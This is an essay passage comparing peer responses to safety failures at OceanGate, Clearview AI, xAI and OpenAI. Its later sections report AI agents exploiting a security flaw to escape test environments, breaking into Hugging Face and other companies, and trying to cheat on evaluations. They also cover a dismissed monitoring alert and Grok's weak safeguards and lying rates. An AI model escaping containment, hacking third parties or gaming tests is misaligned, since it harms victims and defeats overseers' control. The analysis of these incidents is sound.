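Some of OceanGate's partners stopped working with it. A University of Washington laboratory withdrew in 2017 after the company dismissed its concerns about materials for the thruster controls. Boeing stopped after OceanGate didn't follow the recommendations of a feasibility study, although the Coast Guard thinks Boeing's prices were also a factor. The support ship's operator pulled out in 2019 because it feared that Canada might impound the vessel. OceanGate found other suppliers and later another ship.

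Regulators had left room for this. American rules required any submersible with even one paying passenger to meet the standards for small passenger vessels, but OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists", gave them small jobs and operated the Titan in international waters. The Coast Guard had not updated its main guidance on submersibles since 1993, and the international guidelines were voluntary. Unlike Philadelphia Electric, which had to satisfy the NRC before restarting its reactors, OceanGate could operate without a regulator's approval.

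OceanGate's board didn't help either, because Rush dominated his directors and seldom asked for their advice. Pate, by contrast, could go over a chief executive's head to directors who had formed a special committee on nuclear safety.

Customers might have been the best audience for the warning. OceanGate put their fees into its ordinary bank account and quickly spent them on operations, so a few cancellations could have hurt it badly. The letter's signers had kept their criticism professional and private, which suggests that they were trying to prevent an accident, but it also meant that most people who bought a place on the Titan wouldn't have heard from them. A public campaign would also have carried risks, because OceanGate had shown that it would sue a critic.

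OceanGate suspended operations in July 2023, according to Courthouse News. The Coast Guard's investigators made 17 safety recommendations (U.S. Coast Guard, *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025). The National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) found voluntary guidance and U.S. regulations insufficient. The board urged the Coast Guard to convene experts and write new rules based on their findings, Good Morning America reported.

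### The cases side by side

Peers had the most effect on a firm when they did not expel it. INPO kept Philadelphia Electric as a member, which let it keep inspecting Peach Bottom and insist on seeing the company's internal evidence. BIO expelled Turing and returned its dues, giving up whatever influence it had over the company.

Knowing about the danger mattered less than having leverage over the company. Anyone could look up the price of Daraprim, and the submersible specialists understood the problem with carbon fiber five years before the implosion, but none of them controlled anything the companies needed. INPO also had little leverage until the NRC closed the plant.

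| | Philadelphia Electric | Turing | OceanGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could peers see the conduct? | Yes, through regular inspections, though these missed the sleeping operators | Yes, the price was public, but the contracts that protected it were not | Partly; they knew the design but had no right to inspect, and OceanGate hid the crack |
| Did peers control something the target needed? | Partly; INPO's reports went to the insurer and influenced the NRC's review | No | No; partners who left could be replaced |
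| Was there a regulator in the background? | Yes, with the power to keep the plant closed | Yes, for antitrust; it sued more than four years later | Weakly; rules were outdated and OceanGate evaded them |
| What happened? | New executives, managers and operators, mainly after the shutdown | Most of the price increase survived; a court later banned Shkreli from the industry | No certification; five deaths in 2023 |

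## How did the face recognition industry treat Clearview AI?

The specialists who warned OceanGate controlled nothing it couldn't replace. Clearview AI, a small New York company, may look like an easier target because it took its photographs from some of the world's largest technology companies. It copies photographs of people from public websites, including social media, and uses them to run "a search engine for faces", a phrase that appears in a federal appeals court opinion by Hamilton (2026), *In re Clearview AI*.

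Clearview's software turns the geometry of each face into a set of numbers. When a police officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, the software searches for stored faces with similar numbers and returns the matching photographs with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may show the person's name, friends, politics and religion. The New York Times exposed the company in January 2020. Clearview was then advertising three billion images, according to WIRED's *Scraping the Web Is a Powerful Tool. Clearview AI Abused It* (2020).

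### The norm that Clearview broke

Police had used face recognition for years before Clearview, mostly to search pictures that governments already held, such as mugshots. Clearview's innovation was to scrape photographs from websites, copying them in bulk with automated programs, without asking the people in them or the sites that hosted them. Anyone who appeared in a friend's online holiday picture could now turn up in a police search.

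Larger companies could have built such a tool but held back. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, said in 2011 that Google had developed technology for recognizing strangers' faces and withheld it. Other companies did release such tools. Jeffrey Blatt, a technology lawyer who tried Clearview's app, compared it with an existing service called FindFace, according to Biometric Update's *Private and Illinois entities blocked from Clearview AI facial biometrics*. PimEyes, another face search engine, is open to the public.

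It is harder to say whether Clearview's direct competitors shared the norm. They typically sold police the matching software and left them to supply the photographs, since police departments already had mugshots. These vendors may have avoided scraping only because their business didn't require it.

According to a press feature excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Clearview AI scraped the internet to build a facial recognition tool*, Clearview became the field's front-runner by testing legal and ethical limits. Its rivals therefore had both commercial and moral grievances against it.

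### Letters from the platforms

The websites objected first. In January 2020 Twitter sent Clearview a letter demanding that it stop taking data from the site "for any reason" and delete what it had already collected (Newcomb 2020, *What is Clearview AI*). Google (which owns YouTube), Facebook, LinkedIn and the payments app Venmo made similar demands over the following weeks.

None of them appears to have sued, perhaps because they weren't confident of winning. A few months earlier, a federal appeals court had sided against LinkedIn in a dispute with hiQ, a company that scraped LinkedIn users' public profiles. The court thought that federal anti-hacking law probably didn't cover pages that anyone could open.

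Clearview relied on the same idea. It invoked the First Amendment and has argued that it searches only what anyone with a web browser can see, "just like any other search engine such as Google". Google was poorly placed to rebut this because it also copies web pages on a vast scale, although it lets sites opt out.

A platform can hinder scraping without going to court, for example by blocking suspicious accounts or limiting how many pages a visitor may open. Australia's privacy regulator suggested in 2021 that platforms do more of this, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle*. But the platforms had less control over Clearview's supply of photographs than their size suggests, because they couldn't take back pictures that had already been copied, and the same picture often appears on several sites.

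### Oosto and the empty database

Among companies that sell face recognition, the Israeli firm Oosto was Clearview's most outspoken critic. In September 2021, shortly before changing its name from AnyVision, it proposed that vendors give government customers an empty database, which the customers would fill with mugshots and persons of interest. Oosto sent the proposal to Britain's surveillance camera commissioner and to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that tests face recognition software, according to Techdirt's *Controversial Facial Recognition Company Calls Out Clearview, Demands It Ditch Its Database*. Clearview's main attraction was its full database, so it could not have met this standard without giving up its product.

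Later that year the Australian regulator ruled that Clearview had broken the country's privacy law. It ordered the company to stop collecting Australians' facial data and to destroy what it held. Biometric Update's *Oosto backs call for scraped biometrics deletion; Clearview fires back* reported that Oosto's chief executive, Avi Golan, endorsed the decision and called scraping without consent "a serious violation of the right to privacy".

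Oosto stood to gain from the rule it proposed. Its own products already complied, so the rule would have cost it nothing and removed a competitor from the government market. This made Techdirt, a technology blog, suspicious, and it pointed out that incumbents often ask for rules that upstarts can't afford. An empty-database rule would have banned what Clearview sold, rather than just raising its costs.

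The proposal addressed the complaint about consent but not what customers do with the software. Oosto's record shows why that matters. Under its old name, the company supplied public schools in Texas with a system that raised an alert whenever it detected a face on a school's watchlist. In a seven-day test, it produced 164,000 alerts, as many as 1,100 for a single student. Nobody had scraped those faces from the web, and an empty-database rule would not have restricted the system.

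A more serious accusation is disputed. News organizations reported that the Israeli military had used AnyVision's technology to watch Palestinians, and AnyVision threatened to sue them. Microsoft, then an investor in AnyVision, commissioned an audit led by Eric Holder, a former US attorney general. The audit, as quoted in a reader's comment under Techdirt's article, found that the evidence did not show AnyVision's technology powering a mass surveillance program in the West Bank.

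Hoan Ton-That, Clearview's founder and chief executive at the time, answered Oosto by distinguishing two uses of face recognition. He agreed that a system used on live camera feeds should search only for a short list of people, such as those wanted for serious offenses. But he argued that an investigator trying to identify a suspect after a crime needs as many photographs as possible, because a larger collection is more likely to contain the right person and so less likely to produce a false match.

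Ton-That is half right. Suppose the software mistakes one stranger in ten million for the person in the picture. A search of ten million mugshots would then turn up one lookalike on average, and a search of ten billion photographs would turn up about a thousand. If the right person is in the larger collection, his picture should rank above the lookalikes. If he isn't, the officer has a much longer list of innocent people to choose from. Blatt's informal trial offers some reassurance, because searches for people with no presence on the web returned nothing, but he tried the app in 2020, when the database was a small fraction of its present size.

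Ton-That's distinction also explains why the two companies could both sound principled. Each company's standard suited its own product, since Oosto sold systems with no faces in them and Clearview sold one with a database of faces already included.

### The trade associations

Other vendors complained about Clearview more informally. At connect:ID, an identity industry conference held in Washington in October 2021, a government contractor called Clearview "creepy" and another attendee called it "the worst facial-recognition company in the world". These remarks come from Techdirt's *Clearview Is So Toxic Even Other Surveillance Tech Purveyors Want Nothing*, which drew on reporting by Caroline Haskins of Business Insider. According to Techdirt, the vendors feared for their livelihoods because Clearview was giving an already controversial technology an even worse name.

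Anonymous remarks to a reporter are about the weakest sanction there is. These were made at an event where Ton-That and Clearview's vice president of federal sales both spoke. One of the event's two organizers was the International Biometrics + Identity Association (IBIA), a trade body for face recognition vendors, according to Identity Week's *connect:ID 2021 launches in Washington* (2021). IBIA could have kept Clearview off the list of speakers if it had wanted to shun the company.

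There is no public sign that IBIA or the larger Security Industry Association (SIA) refused Clearview membership or expelled it. Quartz's June 2020 list of members of both groups did not include Clearview, but the list was partial. An artificial intelligence conference also gave Ton-That a keynote session in August 2021, according to its program entry, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021). In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited him to contribute to a forum on AI policy. The protests reported in Biometric Update's *AI Insight Forum draws flak with Clearview invitation* came from digital rights campaigners, one of whom compared the invitation to inviting an arsonist to a meeting about fire safety.

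The Security Industry Association (SIA), which represents more than 1,100 businesses, focused on defending the technology. In February 2020, soon after New Jersey's attorney general asked police there to stop using Clearview, an SIA lobbyist testified to the state's legislators, urging them to study face recognition further before restricting it, according to Biometric Update's *SIA testifies to lawmakers as fallout for police from Clearview AI*. Security Today's *Security Industry Association Strongly Opposes the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium* (2020) reports that SIA announced its "strong opposition" that June, after Democrats in Congress proposed to halt most federal use of face recognition.

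The Security Industry Association (SIA) could have written a norm against scraping but did not. *SIA Principles for the Responsible and Effective Use of Facial Recognition Technology* advises buyers to avoid suppliers implicated in human rights abuses, but neither its core principles nor its guidance on police use mentions photographs taken from websites. The omission is more striking because SIA's members in 2020 included Google and Facebook, both of which had told Clearview to stop scraping.

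The silence made commercial sense. SIA was trying to persuade legislators that careful use of face recognition didn't need to be banned. Presenting Clearview as an exception would have meant admitting that the industry's voluntary principles hadn't restrained its best-known company.

### Growth in spite of the criticism

Clearview's database grew from three billion images in January 2020 to ten billion in late 2021. It reached 40 billion in November 2023 and 50 billion by June 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*. By late 2026 Clearview was advertising more than 70 billion, according to its Biometric Update company profile, *Clearview AI*. These figures all come from the company, and one person may appear in many photographs. But the growth leaves little doubt that Clearview kept scraping after the platforms told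 it to stop.

Customers used it more, too. Ton-That put the number of police searches at one million in March 2023 and two million by mid-2024.

Investors weren't put off either. Peter Thiel, who sat on Facebook's board, was among Clearview's first backers. In 2021 the company raised another $30 million, at a valuation of $130 million. According to Biometric Update's *Clearview takes fresh legal hits over Canada class action, UK fine*, estimates in 2025 put a 23 percent stake at about $51.75 million. At that price, the whole company would be worth about $225 million. Even so, Clearview was short of cash. Many of its contracts were small. Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, paid $25,000 for a year, and Chicago's paid nearly $50,000 for two years.

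Some customers left. Raleigh's police dropped Clearview in early 2020 after they tried to find out how the company had used its technology and couldn't satisfy their own auditors. Toronto's police chief ordered his officers to stop using it. But police at Nashville's airport started using it that May, during the controversy, and have kept using it, according to Pipitone's *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020*.

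By 2026 the US government had become a particularly valuable customer for Clearview. In February, Customs and Border Protection was building Clearview into its intelligence and targeting work, and the Army's 1st Special Forces Command gave the company a new contract. In June the State Department moved to buy licenses for police in Colombia. In September the Bureau of Indian Affairs sought six accounts for missing-person investigations without inviting other bidders, and had already been using Clearview for months, according to Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*.

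In August 2026, Biometric Update reported on court records showing that investigators at Immigration and Customs Enforcement had used Clearview's product in protest surveillance, a use the company had once said it did not intend. Clearview has also built an experimental tool that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's background and associates, according to Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*.

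### What the Illinois law did

The one major restriction on Clearview's American business came from a state law older than the company, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires private companies to get a person's written consent before collecting the geometry of their face. People can sue without waiting for a regulator, for $1,000 per violation if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless. If Clearview's database held only a million Illinois residents, damages at the lower rate would come to $1 billion, more than four times what the company was worth.

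The threat worked quickly. Before 2020, staff at Walmart, Macy's, Bank of America and the National Basketball Association had used Clearview's app. In May 2020, facing a suit under the Illinois law, Clearview told a federal court that it was cancelling all non-government accounts and every account in Illinois, where more than 105 organizations had used the app.

A settlement then prevented Clearview from reversing that decision. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had sued separately under the Illinois law, and in May 2022 Clearview accepted a permanent injunction. *Take It at Face Value*, an article from the University of Miami's law review, describes the injunction as a nationwide ban on giving any private company or individual access, paid or free. Hamilton notes an exception for access that complies with the Illinois law. Clearview also had to let Illinois residents opt out.

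So a law in one state kept Clearview from selling to private buyers across the country. It did not stop the scraping, and Clearview could still sell to federal agencies and to police outside that state.

The courts combined a separate group of lawsuits in Chicago. Clearview couldn't afford a large payment to settle them, so in 2024 it offered the plaintiffs the equivalent of a 23 percent stake in the company, payable if it was sold or listed on a stock exchange. People in Illinois would have received ten shares each, those in California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else in the country one. The split gives a rough idea of how much stronger a claim the Illinois law provided.

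The deal placed no new limits on Clearview's business, and it gave the people whose faces Clearview had taken a reason to hope the company prospered. Some of the original plaintiffs' lawyers had reportedly wanted to keep litigating until Clearview went bankrupt, which was a more serious threat than any its competitors had made. The mediator thought a trial might well have used up the company's money before it paid anyone.

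A district court approved the settlement in March 2025. The appeals court rejected it on July 13, 2026, because nobody representing the people with one share each had agreed to the division. The appeals court did not object in principle to payment in equity or to the lack of further limits. Twenty-three state attorneys general had opposed the settlement, according to Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection*.

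### Orders from abroad

Clearview stopped serving Canada in July 2020 under pressure from Canadian privacy officials, who were investigating it and later found its collection of photographs illegal. In February 2026 an appeals court in British Columbia upheld the province's case against it.

Regulators elsewhere have had more trouble. Clearview responded to the Australian order by saying that it had no users or business in Australia and that the regulator had no jurisdiction. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank, agreed and said that the company couldn't comply anyway. To delete every Australian's pictures, Clearview would have to know which faces were Australian. For Illinois, it had tried to avoid pictures whose embedded data placed them in the state, but many social media sites remove that data. In 2024 the Australian regulator decided to take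 no further action, so the order that Oosto had praised did much less than the Illinois suits, in which Oosto had no part.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice over its use of UK residents' images. Clearview challenged both. A tribunal ruled mainly for the ICO in October 2025, and two months later Clearview got permission to appeal again, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview was still fighting the case in October 2026, when it argued that an order to delete data could end its business. If so, the British case could stop Clearview's scraping, which the American settlements did not.

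Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have also fined Clearview. In *60 miliard tváří*, the Czech journalist Vlačihová treats the company as a test of whether Europe can enforce its privacy law, and thinks the test is going badly. Regulators can seize little from a company that has no offices or customers in their country.

### The four tests

Clearview stopped serving shops, banks and private individuals, a change that bears on risk, but it did so in response to a lawsuit. Industry opinion may have had some influence on a smaller change. In late 2021 Clearview submitted its software to NIST, whose accuracy tests SIA calls the "global gold standard". Techdirt objected that Clearview had entered only the test of whether two pictures show the same person, although its business is searching for one face among billions. Clearview entered the search test soon afterward. A good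 score helps a vendor win contracts, so following the norm of testing was good for Clearview's sales. Meanwhile, it kept breaking the norm against scraping.

The companies that accused Clearview were themselves bound to different degrees. Oosto proposed a rule that would have applied to it too, but it was already doing what the rule required. The platforms, by contrast, faced an enforceable law. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a suit under the same Illinois act over software that suggested names for the people in users' photographs.

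None of the accusers gave up much. The platforms lost almost nothing by sending letters, and Oosto would have profited if governments had listened. The biggest sacrifice by any large company came in June 2020, when IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling face recognition to American police and asked Congress to regulate it. They weren't aiming at Clearview, and they left it with three fewer potential competitors for the police customers it was about to depend on.

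Oosto's standard would have applied equally to any vendor that sold a database already full of faces. The industry treated Oosto and Clearview less consistently. Oosto, then called AnyVision, lost a major backer over its conduct in 2020, when Microsoft sold its stake despite the favorable audit. Clearview easily found new backers the following year.

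## How have AI companies responded to a rival's safety failures?

Frontier AI companies tend to be gentler with one another than Oosto was with Clearview. When xAI released Grok 4 without a system card in July 2025, two researchers at rival companies criticized it sharply online. A year later OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, which was a far more dangerous failure. OpenAI's rivals mostly responded by asking questions, searching their own records for similar incidents and urging the whole industry to be more careful.

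### The complaint against xAI

Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic were reacting to Grok's behavior as well as its missing system card. About a week earlier, a previous version of Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI had apologized. According to Al-Sibai, Barak wrote that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. Barak named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's DeepSeek as developers that do publish system cards.

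Marks had noticed that Grok looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. Nolan reported that Marks wondered what tests xAI had run and whether the results warranted more safeguards. xAI said it had adjusted Grok's instructions to stop this behavior and had published the changes. It didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether a system card existed.

Both men wrote as individuals, and Barak said his post was "not about competition". Their concessions about their own companies were modest. Barak wrote that Grok's new "companion mode", whose characters include a jealous animated girlfriend, amplified "the worst issues we currently have" with emotional dependence on chatbots, and "we" presumably included OpenAI. Marks admitted to problems at Google and OpenAI but, in the posts that reporters quoted, not at Anthropic.

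Despite the criticism, xAI kept the US Department of Defense as a customer. It announced a contract with the department worth up to $200 million that same month, according to *Grok 4 Various Things*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had similar deals, so Barak's and Marks's employers were selling to the same buyer.

### What xAI published afterwards

xAI published a card about six weeks after the release. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated August 20, the company reported that Grok 4 answered no more than 1 percent of a large set of harmful requests, even when testers tried to get past its safeguards. It complied more often, 14 percent of the time, in a test where it could use tools and so carry out a harmful task instead of just describing one. On a test of practical virology it scored at least 60 percent, compared with 22 percent for human experts. xAI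 called biology the area of highest concern and said it had added filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons.

In July, xAI released a model with unusual knowledge of biology. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay from the AI Lab Watch blog, the model had no meaningful safeguards at the time. Barak and Marks's criticism was therefore correct, and it concerned a more serious problem than paperwork.

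The new safeguards worked only partly at first. About a week after the card came out, Grok still gave instructions for making a nerve agent when asked directly. It refused by the time the essay appeared, about a week later. xAI had apparently begun to block certain words, which is less effective against determined users than careless ones.

xAI published a risk management framework at the same time, about three months later than it had promised. Under the framework, it could release a model that lied on fewer than half the questions in MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4 lied on 43 percent. The following week xAI released a coding model that lied on 71.9 percent. It explained that the model was less capable than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. That may be true, but the framework had no exception for coding models.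 A limit that a company waives within days doesn't restrain it much.

Barak and Marks may have helped bring about the card and the filters, which closely addressed their complaints. But European Union rules requiring developers to document general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and xAI had just signed the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice. xAI also mentioned in the card that Grok 4 was available to customers in the EU. The law explains the timing at least as well as two posts by employees of xAI's rivals.

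xAI published later model cards much more promptly. Its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, states that the company tested the model before release, and its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, describes similar testing. xAI (2025) updated its framework on December 30 and stated that it complied with California's new transparency law, which took effect two days later. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, covers malicious use, loss of control, and the model's abilities in weapons, hacking and manipulation.

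After that, xAI kept to the norm of publishing model cards but changed their purpose and content. xAI said the main aim of the Grok 4.5 card was to describe the model's capabilities and show where it would be most useful. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, is also mostly about capabilities, though it includes results on self-harm and honesty. A customer would learn a good deal from such a card, but Barak and Marks had asked for evidence about danger.

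Outside ratings did not improve as the documents accumulated. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that in December 2025 xAI received some of the worst possible grades for existential safety, meaning its plans for preventing AI from causing a global catastrophe. It still ranked fourth overall. By July 2026 it had dropped to seventh of nine companies, with a failing grade, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute's reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They also found that xAI's procedures did not tie breaches of its thresholds to release decisions, as the case of the coding model had suggested a year earlier.

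A company's rank depends partly on how its rivals perform, and Meta had moved up from sixth to fourth. Even Anthropic, which came first, got only a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Axios reported. But xAI's failing grade reflected its own performance, and it came after a year in which xAI had supplied most of the documents its critics wanted.

### Sexualized images

The next Grok scandal came around the start of 2026, when users of X, Musk's social network, asked Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly. In its August card, xAI had listed child sexual abuse material among the requests its filters rejected, but that card covered the Grok 4 model, not the image tools.

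Governments responded within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. In January, the European Commission, California's attorney general and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened investigations. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but both companies left them up that month. Google was in an awkward position because removing Grok might have protected people but would also have removed a direct competitor to its own product, Gemini.

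Other AI developers did little publicly. Several sell image generators with stricter rules, so they had a commercial reason to speak up, but regulators were already doing more than another critical post could. xAI's concessions in January came so soon after the investigations and national bans that no one could credit its competitors for them.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose it was. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day.

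OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to intervene. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity by its agents, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Calls for disclosure came mostly from people outside the rival labs. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research center at Georgetown University, asked for far more detail about the incident and more information about how every AI company uses its own models internally. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, posted 13 points for OpenAI to address. The clearest demand from a rival came from John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, according to Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). He wanted a detailed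 transcript and asked whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking, but he didn't call OpenAI irresponsible.

After meeting OpenAI's executives, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defenses, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI* (2026) explained that he wanted complete records of what the agents had done and made these requests instead of seeking damages.

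Delangue's company, Hugging Face, was a victim, but it also benefits commercially when developers use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with Anthropic's best models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so it used a Chinese open-weight model from Z.ai. Delangue promoted this as a victory for open models. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* objected that the Chinese model had only studied the attack afterwards and had not identified the culprit. The computing power Delangue requested would also have helped his own users. Even so, detailed records would have been useful to every company that tests AI agents, including the ones his critics favored.

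OpenAI gave its questioners part of what they wanted:

| Request | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| A detailed account of the incident | Gave a conference talk on August 5 and published a 37-page report on August 26, but left out the instructions it had given the agents |
| Complete records of the agents' activity | Gave outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning |
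| $100 million of computing power | Had not publicly agreed by July 30, but had admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives security teams special access to its models |

The outside investigation was a more substantial concession than OpenAI's own report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described their six days working at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt had posted the 13 points, so OpenAI had let in one of its more persistent questioners. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the week of July 7 to 13, which excluded the warning in June. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a LessWrong essay, criticized OpenAI's own report for quoting almost none of the agents' reasoning and nothing from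 the employees involved.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had also paused parts of its training for two weeks, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, were still on hold. It had isolated its test environments more strictly and expanded its monitoring. If staff can't dismiss an alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes, they must now pause the run. OpenAI estimated that the new controls would increase the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20 percent (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

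OpenAI's explanations for the pause differ somewhat. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company told reporters in August that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, though it had made them more urgent. OpenAI had also concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the attack, posed a "Critical" hacking risk, which required a pause under its own policy. OpenAI did not mention pressure from competitors in either explanation.

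OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to act. Hacking another company is a serious crime when a person does it, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*. Potential investors would want to know whether the company could control its products.

The new controls did not immediately solve the problem. OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

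The most forceful response came from California's government, which sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The suit alleges that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The allegation is unproven, but OpenAI has to answer it in court, whereas it could have ignored Schulman's questions.

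### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had broken into three real companies' systems during tests, starting in April, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*. Neither Anthropic nor the victims had noticed. One model took several hundred rows of data from a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. Another uploaded malicious software to a public code registry, where a security company downloaded it and lost credentials.

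Anthropic presented its incidents as less serious than OpenAI's. It blamed a "misunderstanding" with an outside company, which had given the models internet access by mistake. OpenAI's agents had been trying to cheat on the tests, but Anthropic had found no sign that its own models were. OpenAI's agents had also found a previously unknown security flaw and used it to get out, while Anthropic's models had used no such flaws.

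The distinction is fair, because a model that breaks out of a closed environment is more worrying than one that somebody left connected to the internet. But the affected companies might not care much about the difference, and Anthropic took months to notice what OpenAI discovered in about a week. Only the newest of the Anthropic models stopped when it recognized that its target was real, and Anthropic admitted that even this model had gone too far before stopping.

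Anthropic's account became less flattering over the following weeks. By September 9 it had disclosed a fourth incident. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The contractor's mistake made this behavior possible but did not explain it.

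Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, as The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

That month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) against dismissing the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure. He wrote that every frontier AI company should "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them" (OAI-HF is his abbreviation for the incident). He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He also noted that Anthropic had had incidents of its own, which he called less severe.

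Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic, similar to that of its employees, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. He asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. OpenAI, which had caused the alarm, had little reason to take offense because the proposal didn't single it out.

### Why were rivals harder on xAI?

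The responses differed partly in tone. In 2025 two employees posted criticism of xAI, and in 2026 an executive at a small competitor asked OpenAI for a transcript. No rival is known to have cut off supplies to either company or expelled it from any group. Because so few people spoke, personal temperament could explain some of the difference, but the record can help test several other explanations.

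Shared guilt is a good explanation for why rivals held back in 2026. In July 2025, the other leading American developers could say that they published system cards, even if some had come late. After July 30, 2026, by contrast, Anthropic couldn't attack OpenAI for losing control of its agents without inviting questions about its own. Meta and Google were soon in the same position. But Anthropic says it didn't know about its incidents until OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. Guilt therefore can't fully explain why rivals held back in the first few days, unless they suspected they had had similar incidents, as anyone who ran similar tests had good reason to.

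The target's size explains less. OpenAI was the larger company and could do more damage to a critic, but criticizing xAI was also risky. Its owner was extremely rich and controlled X, where Barak and Marks posted their complaints. In February 2026, xAI was merging with SpaceX to form the world's most valuable private company (CNN, 2026). Size might help explain why rivals said little about Grok's images in January 2026, but regulators' quick action explains it equally well.

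A more convincing explanation is that rivals feared the public would blame the whole industry. People could blame Musk and his company's instructions for a chatbot that praised Hitler, but they might see agents escaping from a laboratory as a fault in the technology that every developer sells. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, warned that the whole industry should prepare for more such attacks and described understanding this one as essential to its success. A rival that denounced OpenAI would have drawn attention to a danger in its own products.

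Protecting the industry's reputation doesn't fully explain why Anthropic disclosed its three incidents, since that aim also gave it reason to keep them quiet. Anthropic may have expected them to leak, or thought they would attract less attention while people were discussing OpenAI. But publishing them made the problem look more widespread and weakened any claim that OpenAI was an exception.

Personal hostility explains the attacks on xAI only in part, if at all. Musk helped found OpenAI, left, and later sued it, which could have influenced Barak but not Marks, whose employer had no such lawsuit with Musk. Hostility also doesn't fit what happened in 2026. Amodei and several colleagues had left OpenAI to found a competitor, and Schulman had left too. If old quarrels decided who criticized whom, they should have been OpenAI's harshest critics, but Schulman asked technical questions and Amodei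 told other companies to examine themselves.

Sincere concern probably played some part in both cases. Barak overcame his reluctance to criticize a competitor, and he was right that Grok lacked basic safeguards. Amodei's fears about uncontrolled agents led him to make commitments for his own company. But if people criticized a failure in proportion to its danger, OpenAI would have received much harsher treatment than xAI.

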